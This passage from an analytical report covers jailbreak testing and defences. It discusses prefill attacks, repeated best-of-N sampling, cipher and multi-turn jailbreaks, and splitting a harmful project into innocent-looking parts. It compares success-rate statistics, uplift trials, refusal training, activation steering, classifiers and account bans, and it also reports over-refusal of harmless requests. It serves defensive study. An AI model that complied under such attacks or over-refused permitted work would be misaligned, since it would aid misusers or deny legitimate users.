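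The tax varied widely between attacks. It reached 92% for one that uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly, even though the test was school-level mathematics. Many-shot jailbreaking, which puts examples of compliance before the request, barely reduced accuracy. An attack's success rate was not clearly related to its tax. To test Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers reworded mathematics problems to be about subjects such as bombs, so that the model's own safety training would make it refuse. Two attacks got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by as much as 26%.

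Nikolić and colleagues found that the tax was about as high on the 405-billion-parameter Llama model as on smaller ones. Newer evidence is less reassuring for defenders. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to Anthropic's models on five sets of science questions, mostly in biology. The small Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%.

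The two studies used different attacks, which may explain the disagreement. In 19 of the 28 jailbreaks, the attacker writes the request in a cipher, and Zhu and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that defeated Haiku 4.5. Greater capability helps a model decode a question, but not recover details that an attacker's rewriting has removed. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker would. Jailbreaks without ciphers reduced the performance of all the models above Haiku by less than 10%.

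Jailbreaks reduced performance more on tasks that needed more reasoning. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on the task set that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the set that needed the least. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost 40%. A jailbroken model may therefore recall facts almost normally but still do badly at a complicated project.

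These accuracy figures all come from harmless questions or stand-ins for harmful ones, as does AISI's 2024 finding that its attacks reduced accuracy only slightly, so they can't prove that a particular harmful answer is correct. But Zhu and colleagues' results are good evidence against assuming that it's wrong, and the researchers advise developers of leading models not to count on jailbreaks making answers much worse.

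### What a near-100% figure needs behind it

Someone has to read the replies before a near-100% success rate from many attempts is believable. Testing the judge on refusals instead is rarely practical. A test with 100 attempts needs a judge that wrongly flags fewer than roughly one refusal in 2,000. Testers could be 95% confident of that only if the judge classified about 6,000 refusals without a mistake. For 10,000 attempts, they would need about 600,000 refusals. Finding one real success for each request usually takes far less reading. Hughes and colleagues had people check every flagged reply in their best-of-N experiments.

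The requests must be clearly harmful, and the test report must state what counts as a success and how many attempts each request got. If the success rate is meant to show how strong an attack is, the report must also give a matching rate for plain requests, sent without the attack. A high rate that meets these conditions shows that the model will eventually answer nearly all the requests in the set.

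Claims that the answers are dangerous need further evidence. Experts have to check whether the answers are correct, or testers have to try them out where that is safe, as with code on an isolated computer. Researchers also have to compare the answers with what the same person could find without the model. None of the studies above that report success rates near 100% includes this comparison.

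## Does single-attempt testing understate risk?

A standard refusal test sends each harmful request once. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* argues that such tests underestimate real-world risk, because an attacker can automate thousands of attempts. The argument needs four premises:

1. A determined misuser can ask again cheaply.
2. One success is enough.
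3. The person can recognise the success.
4. The answer gives real help.

If all four hold, the single-attempt rate understates the risk from determined misusers. Whether they hold depends on what the person is trying to do and which model they are using.

### The price of asking again

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, a 200-token request with a 1,000-token reply would cost about 4 cents, a hundred attempts about $4, and 10,000 attempts about $400. Short refusals would lower the cost, and any reasoning before the answer would raise it.

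But cheap attempts don't help an attacker if nearly all of them have no chance of working, and a provider may ban the account before one succeeds. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of finding a "universal jailbreak", which it defines as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. The researchers sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models, using a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques. Finding a universal jailbreak cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

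These estimates are for a reusable attack, so getting a single answer by luck might cost less. They also assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit but puts in little effort. On some models, an expert who learned from earlier results could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

A misuser can also switch models. FAR.AI expects people to try other models when one refuses, and anyone running an open-weight model has no account that could be banned. Switching helps only if the other model is capable enough to be useful, but for many purposes several models probably are. The first premise is therefore sound for models with weaker defenses but doubtful for the best-defended ones.

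### One answer or fifty

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, someone who needs a single fact will get it after 100 attempts on average. Repeated attempts could also work for a project that needs fifty answers, if all the questions were equally hard. The project would take 5,000 attempts on average, or about $200 at 4 cents per attempt.

Real questions vary in difficulty, and the hardest ones delay the project. The next table uses the Beta distribution from the earlier worked example (α = 0.4, β = 4), which has an average success rate of 9% per attempt. It assumes that the fifty questions were chosen at random and that the attacker makes the same number of attempts at each.

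| Attempts per question | One question answered | All fifty answered | At least 45 of fifty answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74% | under 0.001% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 0.4% | 56% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 11% | 98% |

A success rate of 96% per question gives only an 11% chance of getting every answer in the set from the model. The chance of completing the set is higher if some answers can come from elsewhere, as the last column shows. With 10,000 attempts per question, someone who can look up any five missing answers will complete the set 98% of the time.

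The answers also have to be right. If each one is correct 98% of the time, the chance that all fifty are correct is 36%, and at 90% it is 0.5%. A single undetected error may be harmless in some projects but cause others to fail.

Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* distinguishes one-off bad replies from universal jailbreaks, which work consistently enough to support a harmful process with many steps. Most of the search for a universal jailbreak happens once, before the project starts. A jailbreak that works on three quarters of requests would still fail on twelve or thirteen of fifty questions at the first try. A second or third try will fix most of those failures if they are random, but not if the model always refuses the same questions. For a long project, a reusable jailbreak may therefore matter more than a near-100% success rate that comes from unrelated lucky replies.

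A test of sustained misuse has to check whether the whole project succeeds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the document that reports its test results for the model, includes such a test. An attacker model can call Fable 5.1 up to 400 times, detect when the safeguards block it, and return to an earlier point to try something else. Its goal is to complete a cyberattack, such as encrypting a victim's files, in an isolated environment, and a program checks whether the attack worked. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5.

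Some sustained misuse involves no reply that a judge would flag. Trajectory Labs, a company that tested Fable 5.1 for Anthropic, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for publicly known software flaws. It never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions it got one by combining Fable 5.1's answers to innocent-looking parts of the task with critical steps from a weaker model. Anthropic's policy permits the answers Fable 5.1 gave, so they would pass a refusal test however many attempts it allowed. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have produced similar material, in which case Fable 5.1 added little.

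### Recognising the right answer

Suppose that 2% of attempts get a compliant reply and that 30% of compliant replies are correct. After 500 attempts, an attacker can expect about ten compliant replies, about three of them correct. An expert who can spot a correct reply has a 95% chance of having at least one to use. A novice who picks one of the ten at random has a 30% chance of picking a correct one. After another 4,500 attempts, the novice would have about a hundred replies to choose from, but the chance would still be 30%.

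Novices could do better by comparing the replies. If the three correct replies agree and the seven wrong ones all differ, the most common answer is the right one. But if four of the wrong replies share a mistake, novices will choose that mistake, and further attempts will make it look better supported.

Computer code is easier to check than laboratory instructions, because running an exploit shows whether it works. The program that scores Anthropic's 400-call test shows that this check can be automated, and an attacker could write a similar one. In laboratory work, a person may discover a wrong instruction only after days of effort, if at all.

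There is some evidence that novices struggle with this. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which people with very little laboratory experience attempted biology tasks, some with access to language models and some without. In one task, participants had to choose DNA fragments and chemicals, and the models often suggested the wrong ones. Participants with access to the models submitted their first request for materials sooner, but were about as likely to request the right ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask a good follow-up question, though the trial wasn't designed to test that explanation.

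### From compliance to ability

The same trial is the best available evidence on whether a model's answers give people practical ability. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. They worked without guidance on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus common in gene therapy research.

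The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Participants therefore had roughly what a reliable jailbreak would provide, without having to find one.

The main measure was whether people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with access to the models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five people without access (6.6%), so there was no sign of a benefit on this measure. In a separate survey, subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted completion rates of 27% with the models and 12% without.

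Other results were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with access succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with access also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they didn't finish. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled the tasks. They estimated that access made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times, which includes both a small disadvantage and a large benefit.

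So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. It is good evidence against the large benefit that the forecasters expected, but weak evidence against a moderate one. Among participants with access to the models, heavier use didn't predict success at growing cells, which is a reason to doubt that more replies would have helped them much.

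The models in the trial are also more than a year old. Anthropic now judges that Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic bases this on its own tests and expert exercises, and no published trial has measured such an effect with novices in a laboratory.

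Experts may gain more than novices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise where teams of specialists wrote research plans with the help of Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would take 15 working days. In the part on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in the allotted 16 hours without the model. But no plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often misjudged which technical details mattered. Mowshowitz considers the improvement on earlier models modest, and doubts that this kind of exercise would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it mattered.

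The case that a jailbreak would give an attacker real help is much stronger in hacking, where the model can do the work itself. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote a complete working exploit in 245 of 250 trials on known flaws in the Firefox browser. The test left out some of the browser's defences, and Firefox's developers had already fixed the flaws, so the 98% success rate doesn't apply to up-to-date browsers. The result does show how much capability the safeguards on Fable 5.1 are blocking. Someone who got past them would get a program they could test immediately, without needing the skill to write it.

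The four premises therefore fit some kinds of misuse much better than others. They fit a request for short working code, where the attacker can check each reply automatically. A novice's biology project fits them poorly, because the novice needs many correct answers, can't easily check them and has to carry them out by hand.

### People who ask once

Most people who send a harmful request won't send it thousands of times. At 30 seconds per attempt, 10,000 attempts by hand would take about 83 hours. Some people are curious, angry or in distress, and will give up or calm down after a refusal. For them, the right measure is the chance that a single reply is harmful.

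Two hypothetical models show how misleading it can be to judge the risk from repeated attempts by single-attempt tests, or the reverse. Model A has a 0.05% chance of complying with any harmful request on each attempt. Model B always complies with 5% of harmful requests and never with the rest. An attacker who tried each request up to 10,000 times would succeed on about 99.3% of requests to model A but only 5% of requests to model B. Yet if a million people each sent one randomly chosen harmful request, model A would give about 500 harmful replies and model B about 50,000.

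A developer needs both the single-attempt success rate and the rate after 10,000 attempts. Model B would seem much safer than model A by the 10,000-attempt rate alone, even though it would help a hundred times as many people who ask once. The single-attempt rate alone wouldn't show that an attacker who keeps trying can get almost anything from model A.

The error rate on a safety benchmark also isn't the rate that ordinary users experience. The main tests of harmful requests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) use difficult cases that earlier models had not responded well to, and OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent average use. To estimate how many harmful replies a service gives, a developer would need a sample of real requests, weighted by how common they are.

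### What developers publish

Developers used to differ sharply on how they counted attempts. In late 2025, VentureBeat compared two system cards. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 gave results for campaigns of up to 200 attempts, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5 reported resistance to single attempts.

OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra reports two jailbreak tests. The first measures the share of a fixed set of jailbreaks that the model refused. In the second, attackers adapt over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. OpenAI plots the pass rate against n, and readers need this kind of curve to judge the risk from a persistent attacker. It ran both tests without the public product's filters, so they measure only the model's own resistance.

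Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 gives rates for harmful requests in single messages and in longer conversations, again without the additional safeguards. The model did somewhat worse than recent Claude models on single messages. For the product with those safeguards, the card describes the 400-call test and testing by outsiders. One outside tester, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker to try to get answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 "dual-use" questions, whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses.

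In *Proprietary Problems*, a study for the technology company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 hosted models from five developers with single-message attacks and with attacks that adapt over several messages. The models ranked differently under the two methods.

Here are some of the published figures:

| Model | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Requests refused in cyber jailbreak tests | 91.5% |
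| GPT-6 Astra | Prompt injections, at least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Questions on which Gray Swan's attacker got useful information | 2 of 200 |
| 15 hosted models | Successful attacks in a single message | 2.19% to 64.91% |
| 15 hosted models | Successful attacks over several messages | 7.89% to 88.30% |

These figures can show progress between models on the same test. OpenAI reports that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59% of requests in the cyber tests, and Gray Swan's prompt injections succeeded against it in 27.0% of scenarios within 15 attempts. But the figures for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 can't show which is harder to misuse, because the tests differ in subject, attack and safeguards.

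The 91.5% figure also doesn't show how much repetition helps an attacker. Ten independent attempts per request could get past refusal on anywhere from 8.5% to 59% of requests, depending on how evenly the failures are spread across them. Cisco similarly says of its own results that success in a single message doesn't reliably predict success for an attacker who adapts. But its test over several messages doesn't measure plain repetition, because later messages build on earlier replies.

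For current models, numerical results by number of attempts are easier to find for prompt injection than for harmful requests. A system card may therefore give precise figures for prompt injection but not for how often a persistent user could get dangerous help.

### What a useful report would contain

A useful report would give success rates for both the attack and plain requests at several numbers of attempts, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, because an attack that leads on the first attempt can fall behind later. It would also give the number of attempts needed to reach a success rate chosen in advance, and state whether testers measured or forecast that number.

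The money and time an attack requires matter because 1,000 attempts may take a few dollars or weeks of expert work. The total should include searching for the attack, running the model that judges the replies, and the time people spend reading them. FAR.AI's dollar estimates and the hours Anthropic reports for its outside testers each cover part of this total.

Readers also need to know what counted as success, how often the judge wrongly flagged replies and whether people checked the flagged replies. They also need to know whether the attacker used a chat window or an API, whether prefills were possible and which filters were on. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Cisco has asked developers to document how settings such as temperature, reasoning mode and filtering level affect safety.

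All of this can fit in a short paragraph. For an imaginary model whose requests follow the Beta distribution used above, it might read:

> We sent 200 requests through the public API at temperature 1, with the standard filters on and no prefills. The attack succeeded on 9% of requests at the first attempt, 41% within 10 attempts and 74% within 100. Within 100 attempts, 12% of plain requests succeeded. The attack took 18 attempts to succeed on half of the requests and about 1,170 on 90%, at a cost of up to $50 per request. Two people read every reply that the judge flagged.

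For sustained misuse, the report would also need to state whether one successful attack works on other requests and whether the answers are good enough to use. Anthropic says the field has no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity, and has proposed a four-part scale for cyberattacks. The scale covers how much the jailbreak adds to what the attacker can already do, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. A jailbreak that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on a single request would score low on most of these, even if a test counted that request as a success.

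## Defences against prefills and repeated attempts

A defender can refuse to accept prefills, make each attempt less likely to succeed, or limit how many attempts a person gets. Lowering the chance of success is rarely enough by itself, because unless that chance is extremely small, someone who can keep trying will probably succeed eventually.

### How small the chance must be

Suppose a developer wants someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts at a request to have less than a 5% chance of success. The per-attempt success probability must then satisfy

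1 − (1 − p)^1,000 < 0.05, so p < 1 − 0.95^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.005%,

or about one success in 19,500 attempts. Even checking this is hard. To be 95% confident that a model met the standard on a single request, a tester would need about 58,000 attempts without a success.

Now imagine an attack that works half the time, and a filter that stops 99% of the successes. The filter lowers p from 50% to 0.5%:

| Attempts | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
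|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 4.9% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 39% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 99.3% |

To keep the chance of success below 5% over 1,000 attempts, the filter would have to block 99.99% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. The weaker filter meets the same limit if the provider closes the account after ten attempts. An attacker who can open new accounts has a 4.9% chance with each one, and would need about 20 on average to succeed.

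These figures assume that the filter's misses are random. Repetition would gain an attacker much less if the filter always missed the same requests.

### Which services accept prefills

A provider can block prefills just by rejecting any request whose last message isn't the user's. Anthropic stopped accepting prefills with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June, return an error if a request includes a prefill, and Haiku 5.5, released in October, can do the same. Anthropic has also withdrawn from its API all six Claude models on which Andriushchenko and colleagues reported 100% success, the last in April 2026.

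Other companies have made different choices. In April 2026 Kien Do, a developer at the security company Trend Micro, published a test of prefills on 11 models from several providers. The next table combines those findings with providers' own documentation:

| Service | Prefills | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API, Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 | Rejected | Anthropic |
| OpenAI API | Rejected | Do |
| Amazon Bedrock, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 8B | Rejected | Do |
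| Google Vertex AI | Depends on the model | Do |
| Microsoft Azure, GPT-4o | Accepted | Do |
| DeepSeek API | Accepted through a beta setting | DeepSeek |
| Huawei Cloud | Accepted | Huawei Cloud |
| Common software for running open-weight models | Accepted by default | Do |

Do's entries, which date from April and may have changed, show that the same model can be protected on one service and exposed to prefills on another. OpenAI's interface rejected prefills for GPT-4o, while Microsoft's accepted them. Do quotes an OpenAI engineer who said the company had no plans to offer prefills because they were so effective at getting around its safety training.

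DeepSeek's reference page *Chat Completions API* describes a setting that forces the reply to begin with text the caller supplies. The caller can also supply text for the model's reasoning. Huawei Cloud's documentation, updated in August 2026, recommends the feature for completing code, stories and emails.

The main drawback of banning prefills is that it also blocks ordinary uses. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, written when the company still encouraged prefills, recommends them for skipping introductions, enforcing a data format and keeping a character consistent in role-play. Anthropic's structured outputs feature now guarantees that a reply fits a format the developer defines. It left beta testing a week before Opus 4.6 came out, so developers who used prefills for formatting had a replacement.

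Where services accepted prefills, Do's attacks succeeded in between 0.5% (GPT-4o mini) and 15.7% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of 420 attempts per model. These rates are weak evidence of danger, because one of the attacks' two aims was to make the model reveal its system prompt, and one of the successful responses printed in the paper is a harmless demonstration common in web-security tutorials. Do also gives no success rate for the same requests without a prefill.

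Rejecting prefills doesn't stop an attacker from telling the model to begin its reply with a given prefix, or from repeating a request. Checking only the last message also doesn't show whether the model wrote the earlier replies in the conversation. The most effective of Do's attacks used both an invented earlier reply and a prefill.

### Training a model to change course

If an interface accepts prefills, the model itself has to refuse after a bad opening. Qi and colleagues taught Llama 2 to do this with the extra training described earlier, which cut harmful replies after a five-token prefill from 42.1% to 2.8%. Each training example combines a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, h_1 to h_k, and a refusal r. Training increases

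log P(r | x, h_1, …, h_k),

which makes the refusal more likely after that opening. The value of k varies, so the model practises refusing at different points in an answer. The harmful tokens serve only as input, and the training doesn't teach the model to write them. Ordinary instructions in the training mix help to keep the model useful.

A rate of 2.8% is still far above 0.005%. If every request had a 2.8% chance of succeeding on each attempt, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 94% of the time, though this figure would be lower if the successes were concentrated on a few requests.

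Gautam and colleagues tried a different approach in June 2026, called consistency training, which teaches a model to respond to a request in the same way with a prefill as without one. They first gave the original model a harmful request and recorded its probabilities for the first token of the reply, p_clean. They then added a prefill and trained the model to reproduce those probabilities at every position along it. The training minimises

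average over positions t in the prefill of KL(p_clean, q_t),

where q_t is the trained model's distribution for the next token at position t, and KL is the divergence that Qi and colleagues used to measure the depth of safety training. If the model would normally open with a refusal, it learns to make the opening of a refusal likely at any point in the attacker's text. A small amount of ordinary training on refusals keeps the model from drifting towards compliance in both cases.

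Gautam and colleagues trained the models on ClearHarm requests, with 23 prefills for each, and tested them on 50 AdvBench requests with prefills. Before training, the prefills raised compliance by 52 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B and by 36 on Gemma 3 27B. After training, they had no measured effect on either model. Fifty requests are too few to rule out a remaining effect of a few points, and the researchers didn't test prefills written to defeat the trained models.

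They also tried matching the model's internal states instead of its output probabilities, but this failed. These versions compared the states at the request's tokens, which a prefill can't change because it comes later, so the training had almost nothing to correct. One version left Llama's result nearly unchanged and raised the effect of prefills on Gemma from 36 to 80 points.

The successful version had little effect on general knowledge. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 59.4% to 58.6%. MMLU doesn't measure whether the model refuses harmless requests more often, which is a more likely side effect of training on refusals.

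Training Gemma against ordinary jailbreaks only partly protected it against prefills, reducing their effect from 52 to 34 points on a ClearHarm test, so developers probably need to include prefills in the training. Gautam and colleagues also trained Gemma to stay calm when users kept rejecting its answers, and its ClearHarm result went from 49% to 87%. They label these figures as attack success in one table and as refusals in another, so it is unclear whether this training made the model much less safe or much safer.

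### Restoring refusal while the model writes

*J-Anchor*, published in November 2026, leaves the model's parameters alone and adjusts its hidden states as it runs. The method uses the fact that signals of harm and refusal are strong before the prefill and fade during it:

1. At the label that opens the assistant's turn, before any prefill, the software measures both signals. It expresses them in standard deviations above the average for harmless requests.
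2. If neither signal is high enough, the software leaves the model alone.
3. Otherwise, it sets a target for the refusal signal, equal to the larger of the two measurements multiplied by 2 or 3, depending on the model.
4. At each token of the prefill, it raises the refusal signal to the target if it has fallen short. During the rest of the reply, it does this only when the signal has also dropped below its starting level.

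The next table shows attack success on StrongREJECT, and the share of 300 harmless but alarming-sounding requests, from a set called OKTest, that each model refused:

| Model | Short prefill | 500-token prefill | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.2% → 1.0% | 90.4% → 0.3% | 22.0% → 23.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.7% → 0.0% | 92.3% → 0.0% | 22.7% → 26.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.3% → 0.3% | 91.7% → 0.0% | 11.7% → 17.0% |
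| Qwen3-8B | 67.7% → 3.8% | 90.7% → 11.5% | 11.0% → 11.7% |

Accuracy on two mathematics tests, as graded by a language model, changed by three points or less. Without the second step, Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on the harder test fell from 87% to 43%, because the software also interfered with harmless problems.

The same step is the method's weak point, because a request that doesn't trigger it gets no protection. In one test, a second model wrote several turns meant to lead Qwen3.5-4B towards giving harmful help, and the final reply then began with a 500-token prefill. The defence didn't switch on in 16 of 100 conversations, and 13 of those ended in a harmful reply, compared with one of the 84 in which it switched on.

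The test used greedy decoding and one reply per request, so these low rates don't show how well *J-Anchor* would resist repeated sampling. The attackers also designed most of their altered requests to beat the undefended model, and an attacker who knew about the defence might succeed more often.

Measurements of how often a defence refuses harmless requests also depend on the judge. *Any-Depth Alignment*, which restored refusals by inserting a new turn label, includes a defence that inserts the label every 25 tokens and stops the reply if the model starts to refuse. On Llama, this defence refused 40.8% of a set of harmless requests according to one judge and 11.6% according to another. For *J-Anchor*, the same judges' figures were 7.6% and 7.2%.

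### Filters on requests and replies

A provider can also run classifiers alongside the model. An input classifier reads the request, and an output classifier reads the reply as the model writes it. Fable 5 uses both, and Anthropic's interface returns a refusal when either one blocks an exchange. Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, has a biology classifier in addition to a cybersecurity one, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*.

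A prefill has no effect on a classifier that reads only the request, because the prefill comes after it. The same is true of a monitor that reads the model's hidden state at the end of the request, such as Kwon's probe.

The difficulty is telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Kwon's probe flagged 12% of harmless requests that sounded alarming. Training it on a wider range of harmful requests helped it catch more of them, but raised the false alarm rate to 64%.

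An attacker can also get past an input classifier by rewording the request, and each random alteration may give them another chance. An output classifier helps because it looks for harmful content in the reply, however the attacker obtained it. It can fail if it is less capable than the model it guards. AISI notes that an attacker and a model might communicate in a language or encoding that the monitoring model doesn't understand. An output classifier will also miss a harmful project if the attacker splits it into parts that each look harmless.

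Using both classifiers helps most when they make different mistakes. If each misses 10% of harmful exchanges, 1% get past both when their misses are unrelated, and 10% when they miss the same exchanges.

False alarms limit how strict a filter can be. Suppose 100 requests in every million are harmful, and a filter catches 99% of these but wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest. For every million requests, it will block 99 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones, so about 91% of the requests it blocks are harmless.

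Anthropic lets customers have blocked requests sent to another model instead of refused. In September 2026 it resumed charging for requests blocked before the model writes anything, but only in biology and two other categories where it finds few false positives. Blocked cybersecurity requests remain free, which suggests that the classifier is worse at distinguishing attackers from people doing legitimate security work.

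Published tests rarely show how much the classifiers contribute by themselves. Gray Swan's test of Fable 5.1, for example, measured the combined effect of the model's training and its filters.

### Limiting the number of attempts

A rate limit restricts how fast someone can send requests. At 50 requests per minute, 10,000 attempts would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, so such a limit slows an attack but doesn't stop it. Requests that Anthropic's classifiers block count towards the customer's limit, so the limit slows blocked attempts too.

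A ban limits the total number of attempts, and the provider can use the filter to decide when to impose one. In the imaginary case above, each attempt has a 49.5% chance of triggering the filter and a 0.5% chance of getting a harmful answer past it. If the provider closes the account the third time an attempt triggers the filter, the attacker has about a 3% chance (1 − 0.99^3) of getting a harmful answer before the ban. Attempts that the model itself refuses don't affect this figure.

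The same rule would also catch innocent people. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, someone who sends 100 harmless messages a day would trigger the filter three times in about a month. A provider can reduce this problem by counting only flags that come close together, or by having a person review the account before closing it.

Bans are harder to apply when a business resells access to a model. All of its customers' requests may reach the provider through one account, and closing that account would cut off all of the customers. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced user profiles, which let a business identify the customer behind each request. Anthropic can then restrict or ban that customer alone, and the business can check whether Anthropic has done so.

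Defenders need records to link attempts made on different days. Anthropic requires 30-day data retention for Fable 5 and its successors, which would provide them. It also limits who can try to jailbreak Mythos 5.2, which has the same capabilities as Fable 5.2, by giving access only to organisations that pass its verification programmes.

An attacker may still open several accounts or use stolen ones. Since November 2026 Anthropic's customers have been able to restrict their accounts to approved network addresses, which makes a leaked access key less useful. The release notes don't give the average number of attempts an attacker makes before a ban, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much protection the bans provide.

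### How much expert time a jailbreak takes

Hosted products often combine many of these defences, so testers often measure the effort needed to defeat all of them at once. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. For the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that worked across many requests about biological misuse. For the second, the expert needed a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long.

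AISI credits such progress to additional safety training, real-time monitoring and faster fixes for jailbreaks. The comparison is good evidence that a determined developer can make attacks much harder. But it covers only two systems and one of the best-defended subjects. Once the experts had found their jailbreaks, the two attacks also worked about equally well. AISI also warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk.

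Progress was uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and jailbreaking was often much easier on subjects other than biology. FAR.AI's 2026 cost estimates show a similar spread between models.

A universal jailbreak also calls for a different response from repeated guessing. An attacker who already has one may need only an attempt or two per request, which gives the provider little chance to notice and ban the account, so the provider has to find and fix the weakness. Limits on attempts are more useful earlier, while the attacker is still searching for a jailbreak.

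Even an imperfect defence can give governments and companies time to prepare. AISI expects the cost of building a model with any given ability to keep falling, so other developers will eventually offer the same ability with weaker safeguards. Until then, strong defences on the leading systems can make dangerous uses harder.

### What remains for open-weight models

Most of these defences work only when users reach the model through a provider, so they don't restrict someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately. *J-Anchor* wouldn't help either, because it is separate software that the user can choose not to run.

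A company that hosts an open-weight model for other people can reject prefills, add classifiers and ban customers, just as any other provider can. However, Do found that popular programs for running such models, including Ollama and vLLM, don't by default check who wrote the last message, so the company has to add that check itself.

A downloaded model keeps only the defences trained into its parameters. These include recovery training and consistency training, which can make prefills less effective, and circuit breakers, which best-of-N jailbreaking partly overcame. But AISI notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove a model's refusals altogether. The developer also can't fix weaknesses in copies that people have already downloaded.

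A more lasting defence might be to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, because prefills and repeated attempts can't reliably extract knowledge it doesn't have. AISI reports early evidence that removing certain harmful material from the training data can prevent a model from learning dangerous skills while preserving harmless ones. Someone with a copy of the model could still train it on the missing material. AISI also considers it unclear how precise or effective such filtering can be in practice.
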